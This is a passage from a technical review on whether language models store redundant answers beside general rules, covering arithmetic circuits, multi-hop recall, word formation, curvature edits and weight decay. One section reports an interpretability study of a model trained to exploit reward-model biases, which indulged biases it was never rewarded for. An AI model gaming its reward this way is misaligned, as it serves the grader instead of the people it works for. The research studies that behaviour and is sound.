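Removing the sets has a different effect when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Elhelo and colleagues tested this in Google's Gemma-2-9B with questions about which country a landmark is in. Removing the set for the type of question under test reduced the accuracy of immediate answers by 20% to 72%, but of reasoned answers by only 12% to 30%. They then removed the set for another type of question, choosing the one that did the most harm. This reduced the accuracy of immediate answers by at most 8%, and of reasoned answers by 11% to 31%. These results suggest that a model that writes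 out its reasoning retrieves the fact in one form and uses it in another. If so, the model has both an answer stored for multiple-choice questions and a way of working out the same answer, though it may have to write out the steps to use the second.

### When a shortcut matters most

Two-hop questions are still the best place to look for a stored answer alongside a derivation, and derivation is common there. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features, which can take a person an hour or two per graph. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B's graphs for 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The language model found features for the middle step in 97 graphs, and a manual check found them in two more, so only one graph lacked them. Setting these features to zero made the right answer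 less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

Patel and colleagues used transcoders that each replace a single layer, so the tendency to skip steps is less of a concern. However, they tested for the middle step, and a model would pass that test with or without a shortcut. The 97 graphs show that this model routinely derives the answer, but they don't show how often a stored answer accompanies the derivation.

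Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing for the stored answer in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They studied GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and the stronger Llama 3 8B on questions that chain two, three or four facts. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both in full and fact by fact, so it had everything it needed to derive the answers. To see what the model had worked out by a given layer, they copied its internal activity at that layer into another prompt, which led the model to describe what the activity represented.

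In two-hop questions, the middle step appeared before the answer, as expected if the model derives the answer. With four hops, the order could reverse. In Llama 3, Liu and colleagues could read the final answer at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but could read the first intermediate step at the question's subject only from layer 5.6. This order suggests that the model recalled the answer directly. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the reversal remained after they filtered out doubtful readings.

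Liu and colleagues also disrupted the models' activity at different words and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few words lowered that probability more than disrupting the subject of the question did, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the same disruption lowered it much less than disrupting the subject did. They conclude that direct recall acts as an "intuition-like" signal, which matters more in weaker models and on longer questions.

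If that signal is a stored answer, the model is looking up the answer as well as deriving it. But the signal could be an informed guess from the wording, since a question that ends by asking for an official language rules out most answers before the model has identified the country. Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation as hypothesis-driven. The comparison between weak and strong also rests on only two models, which differ in their training data and in many other ways.

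There is a good reason why shortcuts might survive in models like these, which is that the derivation often fails. Liu and colleagues' counts make it possible to work out how often a model answered the full question when it knew every separate fact:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Four-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 44% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% |

By contrast, the modular addition networks got nearly every unseen sum right once they had learned their rule.

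Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, explain one way the derivation goes wrong. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is "Leopold" and the person in the middle is Maria, after removing cases that a model could answer by a shortcut. In 568 prompts about chains of three people, the model named the right person 52.3% of the time and the person in the middle 42.4% of the time. The error in the Mozart example would occur because the model identifies Maria only in its late layers, after the earlier layers that hold much of what it has stored about her, so "Maria" scores higher than "Leopold".

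A stored answer to such a question would be useful even though the model has the facts to derive it, because it would raise the right answer's score when the derivation falls short. In modular addition, the rule almost never fails, so a lookup beside it can reduce the training loss only slightly, whereas a lookup beside an unreliable derivation can reduce it a lot. This is the main difference between the two cases, and it weakens any direct inference from the arithmetic networks to language models.

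### Lookups inside a rule

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines stored answers and general computation when it adds. Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59 and found two routes running in parallel. One route estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit. There, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answers "95".

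Lindsey and colleagues call the features that combine the two numbers "lookup table" features, and say the model has memorized the addition table for single digits. The entry for 6 and 9 works for 36 + 59, 16 + 79 and every other pair with those endings, so a table of 100 entries supplies the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The route that computes the last digit couldn't work without this table, so the stored entries are part of the rule and not redundant answers kept alongside it.

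The model also used the entry for 6 and 9 in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, to predict the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry's feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the model had used a stored link from this citation to its year, the replacement would not have changed the prediction in that way. Other researchers argue that language models' arithmetic consists entirely of such partial methods, with no single algorithm behind them.

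### A specific habit beside a general one

The clearest example of coexistence in the study of Claude may concern behaviour rather than facts. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The developers rewarded it for indulging some of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but it also indulged others that they had never rewarded. After writing a poem, for instance, it often added a second rhyme about the task. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases reduced the chance of that extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%, so the model had a general mechanism that applied beyond its training examples.

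When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The general mechanism could have produced that answer, but it contributed only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, had stronger direct links to "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues infer that training both strengthened the general mechanism and taught the model a specific habit of mentioning chocolate.

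This fits the definition of a redundant lookup better than the Dallas case does, because the model demonstrably applied the general mechanism to cases outside its training. When the researchers pushed the general features below zero, the answer changed to "vegetables". As with Texas, pushing features below zero does more than switch a route off, so the habit might still have produced "chocolate" by itself. The example's main weakness is that the direct links appear in an attribution graph for a single prompt and, like the direct link from Dallas to Austin, could be artefacts of the replacement model.

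## The view that most rules are collections of partial rules

A network can learn partial rules, which cover more questions than a lookup but fewer than a general rule. For example, "two even numbers have an even sum" applies to a quarter of all sums, including ones absent from the network's training data, but it doesn't give the exact answer. On the third view, large networks consist mostly of overlapping partial rules like this, so most of what they learn is neither a lookup nor a general rule.

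The way networks train gives some reason to expect this, because gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss now. If a network has been giving every candidate answer equal probability, a partial rule that correctly rules out half of them lowers the loss by ln 2, about 0.69, on every question it covers, whether or not the network has learned anything else about addition. The network can therefore learn partial rules one at a time, without having to find a complete method all at once. Ordinary arithmetic has many such partial solutions, though Varma and colleagues assume that modular addition has none.

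### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four open language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". The questions covered the four basic operations on whole numbers up to 300. The main results come from Llama 3 8B, and the other three models, including one with 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

To find which parts of the model mattered, the researchers replaced one part's activity at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic problem and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carry the two numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, neurons at that position build up the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's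 behaviour.

The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the question. One neuron in layer 24 is most active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those answers. That range takes in about 4,200 of the 45,000 or so subtractions in the study's range that don't give a negative answer. Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a heuristic, and they sorted the heuristics into five types:

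- Range neurons respond when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain interval.
- Modulo neurons respond to a particular remainder, such as the remainder 0 after division by 2.
- Pattern neurons respond to certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place with a 2 in the units place.
- Identical-operand neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction they can promote the answer 0.
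- Multi-result neurons, which occur only in division, promote a small set of unrelated answers.

A few heuristics together can pick out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though none of them can alone. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another adds a point to every answer ending in 8, and a third adds a point to every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178 tied. Of these, only 158 also gets the third point, so it has the highest score. The real model does this with many more neurons, each adding a little.

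Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by ablation. They set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero, then tried 100 questions that the heuristic should cover and 100 that it shouldn't. Accuracy on the covered questions fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on the other questions. They also removed neurons separately for each question, choosing those whose heuristics applied to it. In the open model Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

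Most answers survive the loss of any one heuristic, so the model has spare capacity. But the backup consists of other partial rules, not a stored answer to 226 − 68. This complicates using ablation to look for redundant stored answers. If an answer survives after researchers remove what looks like the rule, they may have removed only part of it.

The criteria for sorting neurons into types were fairly loose. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to some heuristic, but it had many intervals, remainders and digit patterns to try. It counted a match if as few as 60% of the questions that most activated a neuron were ones the heuristic should cover. The ablations are better evidence because they show that these labels predict which questions a neuron matters for.

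### Trigonometry in the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and the others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. To add, the models rotate the helix for one number by the amount of the other, much as the small networks did for addition modulo 113.

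To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with the representation of the right number. Copying in the full representation raised the right answer's logit by 8.3 at the most effective layer, and copying in a nine-term version rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.2. They then traced the sum through the model and found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the answer, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

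The two sets of measurements are compatible. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 can be described as either a heuristic or a wave that repeats every 10. A wave that repeats every 100 is high over a stretch of neighbouring numbers, so it looks like a range heuristic. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves of these periods, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

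The conclusions are harder to combine, because one study concludes that the models use a definite algorithm and the other that they use none. Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that they couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and that their algorithm could be one method among several. GPT-J also adds two numbers below 100 correctly only 80.5% of the time, which is poor for a model that supposedly has a general method.

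Partial rules can add up to a general rule, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds partial rules even in networks that do modular addition. Each neuron is active for a family of answers spaced roughly evenly around the circle, and the network finds the right answer where the families overlap. If the overlaps single out the right answer for every input, the partial rules together are the general rule. Showing that large networks lack general rules therefore requires finding cases where the partial rules don't form a complete method.

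### Adding months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a general method but fails to complete it when answering questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It represents the months in a circle, so it could have moved six places round the circle instead.

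They showed this by copying activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model produced the number, though sometimes with an extra 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum for one repeating period.

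These neurons have a much wider scope than "bag of heuristics" suggests, but the step that follows is narrower. For offsets of up to a year, the model got 82% of the month questions right, and most of its mistakes came when the answer had to wrap round past December. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activity into an ordinary sum still revealed the correct total, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. So the model counts months by combining a step that works on many kinds of question with one that works only for some totals.

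In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) also found that heuristics can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. In three Llama 3 models, the same core group of neurons helped to answer a calculation whether it appeared in symbols, in Python code or in a word problem. When a model answered correctly in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activity from the success into the failure corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions. The copied activity already carries much of the answer, so the experiment shows that the formats share the last part of the calculation but gives less evidence about how they reach it.

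### Comparing new words with stored ones

Arithmetic has exact answers, so a complete rule is possible in principle. Word formation is less regular, and a network might generalize there by comparing a new word with familiar ones. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-J with English nouns made from adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" (available, availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfish, selfishness). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are split between the two.

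The researchers couldn't tell from a correct new noun how GPT-J had produced it, so they built two simpler models of the process and trained both on words from GPT-J's training text. The first learns rules such as "after -tive, add -ity" and applies the most reliable one that fits. The second stores every example instead of learning rules. It adds up how similar a new adjective is to all those that take "-ity" and to all those that take "-ness", then picks the suffix with the larger total. The researchers then gave GPT-J and both simpler models 50 invented adjectives for each ending.

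The rule model and the analogy model made identical predictions for "-able" and "-ish", so only the mixed endings, "-ous" and "-ive", could distinguish them. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model predicted "-ity". The analogy model predicted "-ness", as did GPT-J, when it counted every occurrence of a word, because the similar word "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. Across the "-ous" words, this version of the analogy model agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the better of two rule models. For "-ive", the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. These results slightly favour analogy.

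For the regular endings, Hofmann and colleagues used word frequency, as Alegre and Gordon had done with people. They compared GPT-J's preference for the noun that occurs in its training text with its preference for the one that doesn't. They argued that if a rule produces "selfishness", the word's frequency in that text shouldn't matter. But GPT-J was more confident about nouns that appeared there more than 100 times than about those that appeared ten times or fewer, for all ten endings they tried, including the most regular. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule.

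That conclusion goes too far because it assumes that a model with a rule wouldn't also store the words the rule produces, which is the assumption Langacker objected to in linguistics. A model with both a rule and a redundant lookup for "selfishness" would show the same frequency effect.

As further evidence, Hofmann and colleagues note that frequency made the most difference for the endings where GPT-J was least confident. But they measured the difference as a percentage, so a rule with lookups beside it would produce the same pattern. Suppose a stored noun adds 1 to the right form's lead over the wrong one. The lookup increases the lead by 10% if the rule already gives a lead of 10, but by 50% if the rule gives a lead of only 2.

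The frequency effect does show that GPT-J stores a great deal about individual regular words. If the analogy account is right, these stored words aren't lookups in the sense used so far, because a lookup affects only its own input. "Manipulativeness" would help determine the noun for "pepulative" and other similar adjectives, with more influence on the more similar ones. Removing the stored examples would then also remove the ability to generalize.

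### Separating weights by curvature

Another way to find out how widely a network uses its pieces is to look at the weights themselves. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted the weights of language models by curvature. Take a trained network and change its weights slightly in some fixed combination, which researchers call a direction. If the loss rises steeply, the loss is sharply curved in that direction, and if it hardly changes, the direction is flat. Near a point where training has settled, a change of size d raises the loss by about

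½ × curvature × d²

For a single memorized passage, some directions are very sharply curved, because a small change along them makes the network continue the text incorrectly. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many passages. Suppose that a direction used by all of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 1 for each, while a direction used by one memorized passage has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the shared direction is more curved after averaging, and the flat directions include those that matter a lot to a few passages.

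The researchers estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. In three of its later layers they kept the most curved directions, which held 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They then measured how much of its original score the model kept on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
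| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text supplied with the question | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model lost nearly all of its ability to recite memorized text, but its logical reasoning was almost unaffected, as one would expect if flat directions hold memorized text and curved ones hold general abilities. The effect on its recall of facts was in between, and it retained common facts best. Its accuracy in naming countries' largest cities barely changed, while its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

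The edit damaged arithmetic at least as much as factual recall. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and could still work out which numbers to add, but it gave the total of 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. If the model added with a single general procedure, one might expect that procedure to survive the edit, as logical reasoning did. A collection of narrow heuristics would be more fragile, since each applies to only some sums and so looks flat on average.

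Another explanation is that most text contains no sums, so even a perfect addition algorithm would go unused on most passages and could have low average curvature for that reason alone. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions may hold "precise and sophisticated structure", and cite the helix as a possible example. Their method measures how much of ordinary text depends on a direction, not how many sums the direction can handle. Exact calculation may also be easier to disrupt than reasoning in words. Removing one stored sum at a time could settle the matter, but the edit is too coarse for that. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) notes that the related edit it investigates can't delete particular pieces of information that precisely.

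The same technique gave a clearer result for images. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. After the edit, the network gave the memorized label for 3.5% of the randomly labeled photographs, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. The network could evidently have classified most of these photographs correctly before the edit, but the memorized exceptions overrode the more general computation. So a narrow partial rule and a broad one can apply to the same input, even when they disagree.

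### Whether more training would merge the pieces

Someone who favours the replacement view could accept all this and say that partial rules are an intermediate stage. With more training or a larger network, they would merge into a complete rule, and the narrow ones would disappear, as the lookups did in modular addition.

Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of a change of this kind in Pythia 6.9B, which they checked every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The heuristics found at the end appeared gradually, and at each earlier checkpoint they already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. But the model was already good at arithmetic by step 23,000, so the researchers could have missed an earlier period of plain memorizing. Grokking also sometimes took about a million steps, so a change might have appeared if training had continued.

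Evidence from word formation counts against this reply. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose nouns for invented adjectives. GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63% of the "-ive" words, while GPT-4, the larger model, agreed on only 44%. GPT-4's choices also followed the frequencies of individual words more closely than people's choices did. Both models are now old, and comparing two models from different developers is a poor test of the effect of size.

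The most relevant recent evidence suggests that the form of the task matters as well as the amount of training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports on models trained only on addition. When every number was short enough to be a single token, one model grokked, while another trained by the same method from different random starting weights never generalized. With nine-digit numbers, models trained by two different methods both developed the same repeating structure, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. This is probably because a model that writes a long answer in chunks has to compute each chunk as a remainder and carry the rest, which it couldn't do with a collection of rough estimates of size. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied numbers that fit into one token, which puts less pressure on a model to learn exact remainders. Some of the patchiness they found may therefore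 come from how these models split numbers into tokens.

If most rules are made of pieces, the pieces can be compared by how many inputs they cover. A stored link from 100 + 50 to its answer covers one input. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 covers thousands of subtractions, and the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B cover ordinary sums as well as months, weekdays and hours. A lookup is the narrowest kind of piece, and it is redundant when broader pieces already give the right answer for its one input. Whether training keeps it would depend on how much it still adds to the pieces' combined score and on the penalty for its weights.

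## Does weight decay remove a stored answer that has become redundant?

Weight decay shrinks a redundant lookup but doesn't always remove it. For a simplified network, Varma and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the share of the output a lookup still contributes once a rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights. That share can be anything from a sizeable fraction to zero. The shrinking also takes time, and a language model may not be trained for long enough.

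### How the penalty divides the work

Suppose a network has a rule and a lookup table that give identical logits on every training question. Let r be the strength of the rule and m the strength of the lookup table, and assume their logits add. The training loss then depends only on the total, r + m. Weakening the table by 0.1 and strengthening the rule by 0.1 changes no training answer, so the best split is whichever has the lowest weight penalty.

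To work out the penalty, Varma and colleagues start from a simple network with κ layers. Doubling every weight in it multiplies the output by 2 to the power κ, because each layer doubles what it receives. Giving a circuit strength s therefore takes weights that are s^(1/κ) times as large. If P is the circuit's parameter norm at strength 1, which makes it a kind of unit cost, the whole penalty is

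½α × (P_rule² × r^(2/κ) + P_lookup² × m^(2/κ))

Suppose κ = 1, the rule has a unit cost of 1, the lookup table has a unit cost of 2, and their total strength is 1. Leaving out the constant factor ½α, the weight decay penalty is 1 if the rule supplies all the strength, and 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8 if the table supplies a fifth of it. The mixture has a lower penalty because the penalty grows with the square of the strength, so the first small amount of strength in any circuit adds almost nothing.

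With κ = 2, the penalty grows in proportion to the strength. The rule adds 1 per unit of strength and the table adds 4, so giving the table any share increases the total penalty. When κ is above 2, each additional unit of strength adds less than the one before it, and the penalty is again lowest when all the strength is in the rule.

Below 2, the best split is the one where a little more rule costs exactly as much as a little more lookup. Differentiating the penalty gives

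P_rule² × r^(2/κ − 1) = P_lookup² × m^(2/κ − 1)

so each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)). Varma and colleagues prove this, together with the result for κ of 2 or more, as Theorem D.4 in an appendix to their paper. For unit costs of 1 and 2, the theorem gives these splits:

| κ | Lookup's strength compared with the rule's | Lookup's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 20% |
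| 1.2 | 1/8 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 1/64 | 1.5% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0% |

Varma and colleagues' toy simulation of grokking used these same costs and κ = 1.2. Although they use it to illustrate a rule taking over, their theorem implies that the lookup table's optimal strength in the simulation is an eighth of the rule's. This ratio doesn't depend on α, the strength of weight decay. Stronger decay weakens both circuits, but it doesn't remove the lookup table when κ is below 2.

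### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem relies on assumptions that real networks break. So although most networks have at least two layers, it doesn't follow that κ is at least 2 and redundant lookups always disappear.

This analysis adds the two penalties separately, which is correct only if the circuits share no weights. Suppose a lookup uses the rule's first and last layers and adds a single layer of its own. Strengthening the lookup then requires enlarging only that layer, so the penalty grows with the square of the lookup's strength, as it does when κ = 1. The first small increase in strength adds almost no penalty, so the lookup can survive in a deep network.

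Some evidence suggests that circuits do share parts in this way. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traces connections in language models trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong answers mixed in. The connections that the models need to answer unseen questions correctly appear to be a subset of those they need to reproduce the wrong answers, which suggests that the models memorize by adding to the circuit that applies the rule. The wrong answers were exceptions to the rule, though, and a model might store redundant answers differently.

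The theorem also assumes that both circuits give the same logits on all the training data. This assumption fails if a lookup helps on examples where the rule does badly, as a stored answer to a two-hop question can. Keeping the lookup could then reduce the training loss by more than it adds to the penalty, whatever the value of κ.

The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, but training may never reach it. When κ is above 2, the penalty rises fastest while a circuit's strength is near zero. A network that relies entirely on its lookup table would therefore increase its loss by starting to build a rule, even if a finished rule would have a much lower penalty. The same obstacle would stop a network with only the rule from returning to a lookup table. This follows from the formula for the penalty, and it's one possible reason why a network's history affected which circuits it used in the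 ungrokking experiments.

### Mixtures of rule and memory

According to Varma and colleagues' theory, when the rule and the table were about equally efficient, a network could end up with just one of them or keep both. At least six of the 200 networks they trained just above the critical dataset size seemed to keep both. Those networks' accuracy on unseen sums rose late and stopped partway, a pattern Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They suspect that many of these networks would have generalized fully with more training, so the results don't prove that a mixture can last.

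The gradual shift from memory to rule as the dataset grows is better evidence. The researchers measured it by comparing networks with similar parameter norms that started with a working rule and were then trained on subsets of different sizes. If κ were 2 or more, the theorem would predict an abrupt switch at the critical size from using only the table to using only the rule. Instead, the ratio between the two logits changed smoothly. The transformers have more than two layers of weights, so κ seems to be lower than the number of layers would suggest, as expected if the circuits share weights.

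However, κ may not be far below 2. The ratio changed about a millionfold while the number of training sums rose less than fourfold. If the table's unit cost doubled over that range, the theorem's exponent would have to be about 20, which corresponds to a κ of about 1.8. A table with a unit cost 10% higher than the rule's would then keep 15% of the rule's strength, and one with twice the rule's unit cost would keep about a millionth.

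This estimate is rough because the researchers' indirect measure of memory attributes some of the memory's contribution to the rule. In semi-grokking networks, it even gave the memory a large negative score for correct answers on the training sums. If the estimate is about right, a network keeps a sizeable redundant table only when the table's weight penalty is nearly as low as the rule's.

### How long the shrinking takes

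A network reaches the split in the theorem only if training continues for long enough. Once the rule gives the right answer confidently, the training loss has little effect on the lookup. The size of the loss gradient on the right answer's logit is 1 minus the probability of that answer, so at a probability of 99.99% it is a ten-thousandth of its maximum. If the lookup is still stronger than its final share at that point, weight decay is the main influence on it.

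*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a version of this for networks trained on squared error, in the limit of very weak decay and very small learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. After a network fits its training data perfectly, the loss only keeps its weights among the settings that fit the data, and decay moves them towards the setting with the smallest parameter norm.

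Musat illustrates this with a model that multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. It trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, the model quickly reaches about 0 and 2, which fits that example but would give the wrong answer for 3 + 1. Decay then slowly moves the weights to 1 and 1, which is correct addition, and the squared norm falls from 4 to 2. The two weights need the same norm to produce the same output, and decay split the output between them without removing either, in line with the theorem for κ = 1.

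For a weight that nothing else supports, the speed of shrinking is easy to calculate. Under AdamW, a common training method, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − (learning rate × weight decay). After many steps, the share left is about

exp(−learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, ordinary values for training a language model, weight decay alone halves a weight about every 23,000 steps and leaves exp(−3), or 5%, of it after 100,000 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If it falls steadily to zero over those 100,000 steps, its average is half as large, and exp(−1.5), or 22%, of the weight remains. If a lookup becomes redundant halfway through such a run, its weights keep 69% of their size, because only half the steps remain and the learning rate is already low.

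The lookup's effect on the answer can shrink faster than its weights. If the lookup passes through two layers of its own, and the weights in both shrink to 22% of their original size, its output falls to 5%. With a constant learning rate, the output would fall to 0.25%.

Researchers usually train small arithmetic networks with much stronger decay. Varma and colleagues' default settings were a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, which would shrink a weight to 2% of its original size in 4,000 steps if the training loss did nothing to maintain it. In one run they tracked closely, the memory's contribution to the correct answer's logit was close to zero by about step 4,000. But that contribution had grown between steps 200 and 1,500 while the network's overall parameter norm fell, so the training loss must still have been strengthening the lookups.

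The calculation could be wrong in either direction. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way can still produce a normal-sized step and preserve a lookup. In a language model, gradients from other text would probably outweigh it. But those gradients may also support the same weights for unrelated reasons, since one weight usually takes part in many computations.

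Kataria's experiments show that weight decay isn't the only influence on when a network generalizes. In a fit to 297 runs that generalized, cutting decay to a tenth made networks take about 4.4 times as long to generalize, rather than the ten times expected if decay alone set the timing. Training stopped at 150,000 steps, when fewer than 60% of the networks with a decay of 0.1 had generalized. Some of the networks that Kataria counts as failures may just have been slow, which would help reconcile those results with the cases of grokking under weak decay.

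### Networks that have to memorize wrong answers

Several researchers have tested how weight decay affects memorization by putting wrong answers into the training data. In *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained a network with 500 neurons on half of the possible sums modulo 97 and gave 35% of those sums random labels. Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong labels and got nearly all the unseen sums right.

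In this network, the neurons that carry the rule have weights that follow a regular wave, while the memorizing neurons have irregular weights. The researchers scored every neuron for regularity and removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the least regular neurons first, the network gradually stopped giving the wrong labels it had memorized but still did well on the unseen sums. When they removed the most regular first, it kept giving them and got worse at the unseen sums.

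The network also got worse at the training sums with correct labels. It had seen the right answers to about 3,000 sums. If it had stored these redundant answers too, it should have been able to keep giving them, as it did with the wrong labels. It seems to have relied on memory mainly for answers the rule couldn't supply, even though it was trained without weight decay.

That doesn't settle the question for other networks. A lookup too weak to give the answer alone could still have been present. Doshi and colleagues also trained on squared error, which sets a fixed target for the right answer's score, so adding a lookup to a full-strength rule would overshoot the target and increase the loss. With the usual loss for language models, by contrast, raising the right answer's score always lowers the loss at least a little.

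Doshi and colleagues then added weight decay. At a weight decay of 5, the network memorized only some of the wrong labels and gave the true answers to the rest. At 15, it memorized almost none of them, so its accuracy was about 65% on the training labels but 100% on unseen sums. It first learned both the rule and the wrong labels, then suddenly lost the wrong labels. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. At a weight decay of 20, the network also lost the rule after learning it, as all its weights shrank towards zero.

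A wrong label is an exception, so forgetting it raises the training loss. Decay strong enough to remove exceptions should remove redundant lookups more easily, because removing them raises the loss very little. But the decay here was extremely strong. Even at the setting of 5, the product of the learning rate, the decay and the number of steps is 100, compared with 3 or less in the language-model example.

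Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on sums modulo 113, again with many wrong labels. They used a weight decay of only 0.1 but trained for 200,000 steps. At their default settings, a weight would have shrunk to about two billionths of its original size if the training loss had done nothing to maintain it. The larger networks still reproduced the wrong labels at the end, so the loss must have maintained the weights that stored them. The loss does much less to maintain a redundant lookup, so the survival of these exceptions doesn't show that a redundant lookup would survive.

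These networks also learned more of the rule than their answers showed. Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights into frequencies and kept only the strongest one. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the reduced network got nearly all the unseen sums right. The removed frequencies still fitted most of the wrong labels. One could look for redundant lookups by comparing the removed part's accuracy on correctly labelled training sums with its accuracy on unseen sums.

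Unlike Doshi and colleagues, Liu and Lu couldn't cleanly separate the rule from the memory by sorting whole neurons. Dividing the neurons into two groups improved accuracy on unseen sums much less than filtering the frequencies did. A single neuron often carried some of both the rule and the memory, which again conflicts with the theorem's assumption of separate weights.

### What normalization changes

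Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. With these layers, a stored answer can remain in the weights but have little effect on the network's output.

Doshi and colleagues tested batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's activity over a group of examples and then multiplies it by a learned factor. The network learned small factors for the memorizing neurons and larger ones for the neurons that carry the rule. It gave correct answers to the mislabelled sums, but about the same number of memorizing neurons remained. In the other architectures they tried, a one-layer transformer and a three-layer network, batch normalization wasn't enough, and only weight decay made the networks stop giving the wrong labels.

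Language models mostly use a different kind of normalization, which rescales all the activity at one position in the text together. Suppose the rule contributes 10 to the activity and a lookup contributes 1. If decay halves both, the contributions are 5 and 0.5, and normalization scales them back up in the same 10-to-1 ratio. The lookup's share falls only if the training loss restores the rule's weights while the lookup's weights keep shrinking.

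Normalization can also make a redundant lookup less useful. Suppose the activity that favours the right answer has size 10 and unrelated activity at right angles to it has size 5. After rescaling to a total length of 1, the part that favours the answer is 0.894. A lookup that adds 1 in the same direction raises that to 0.910. This part grows by 10% before rescaling but by less than 2% after it, so the training loss puts less pressure on the network to keep the lookup.

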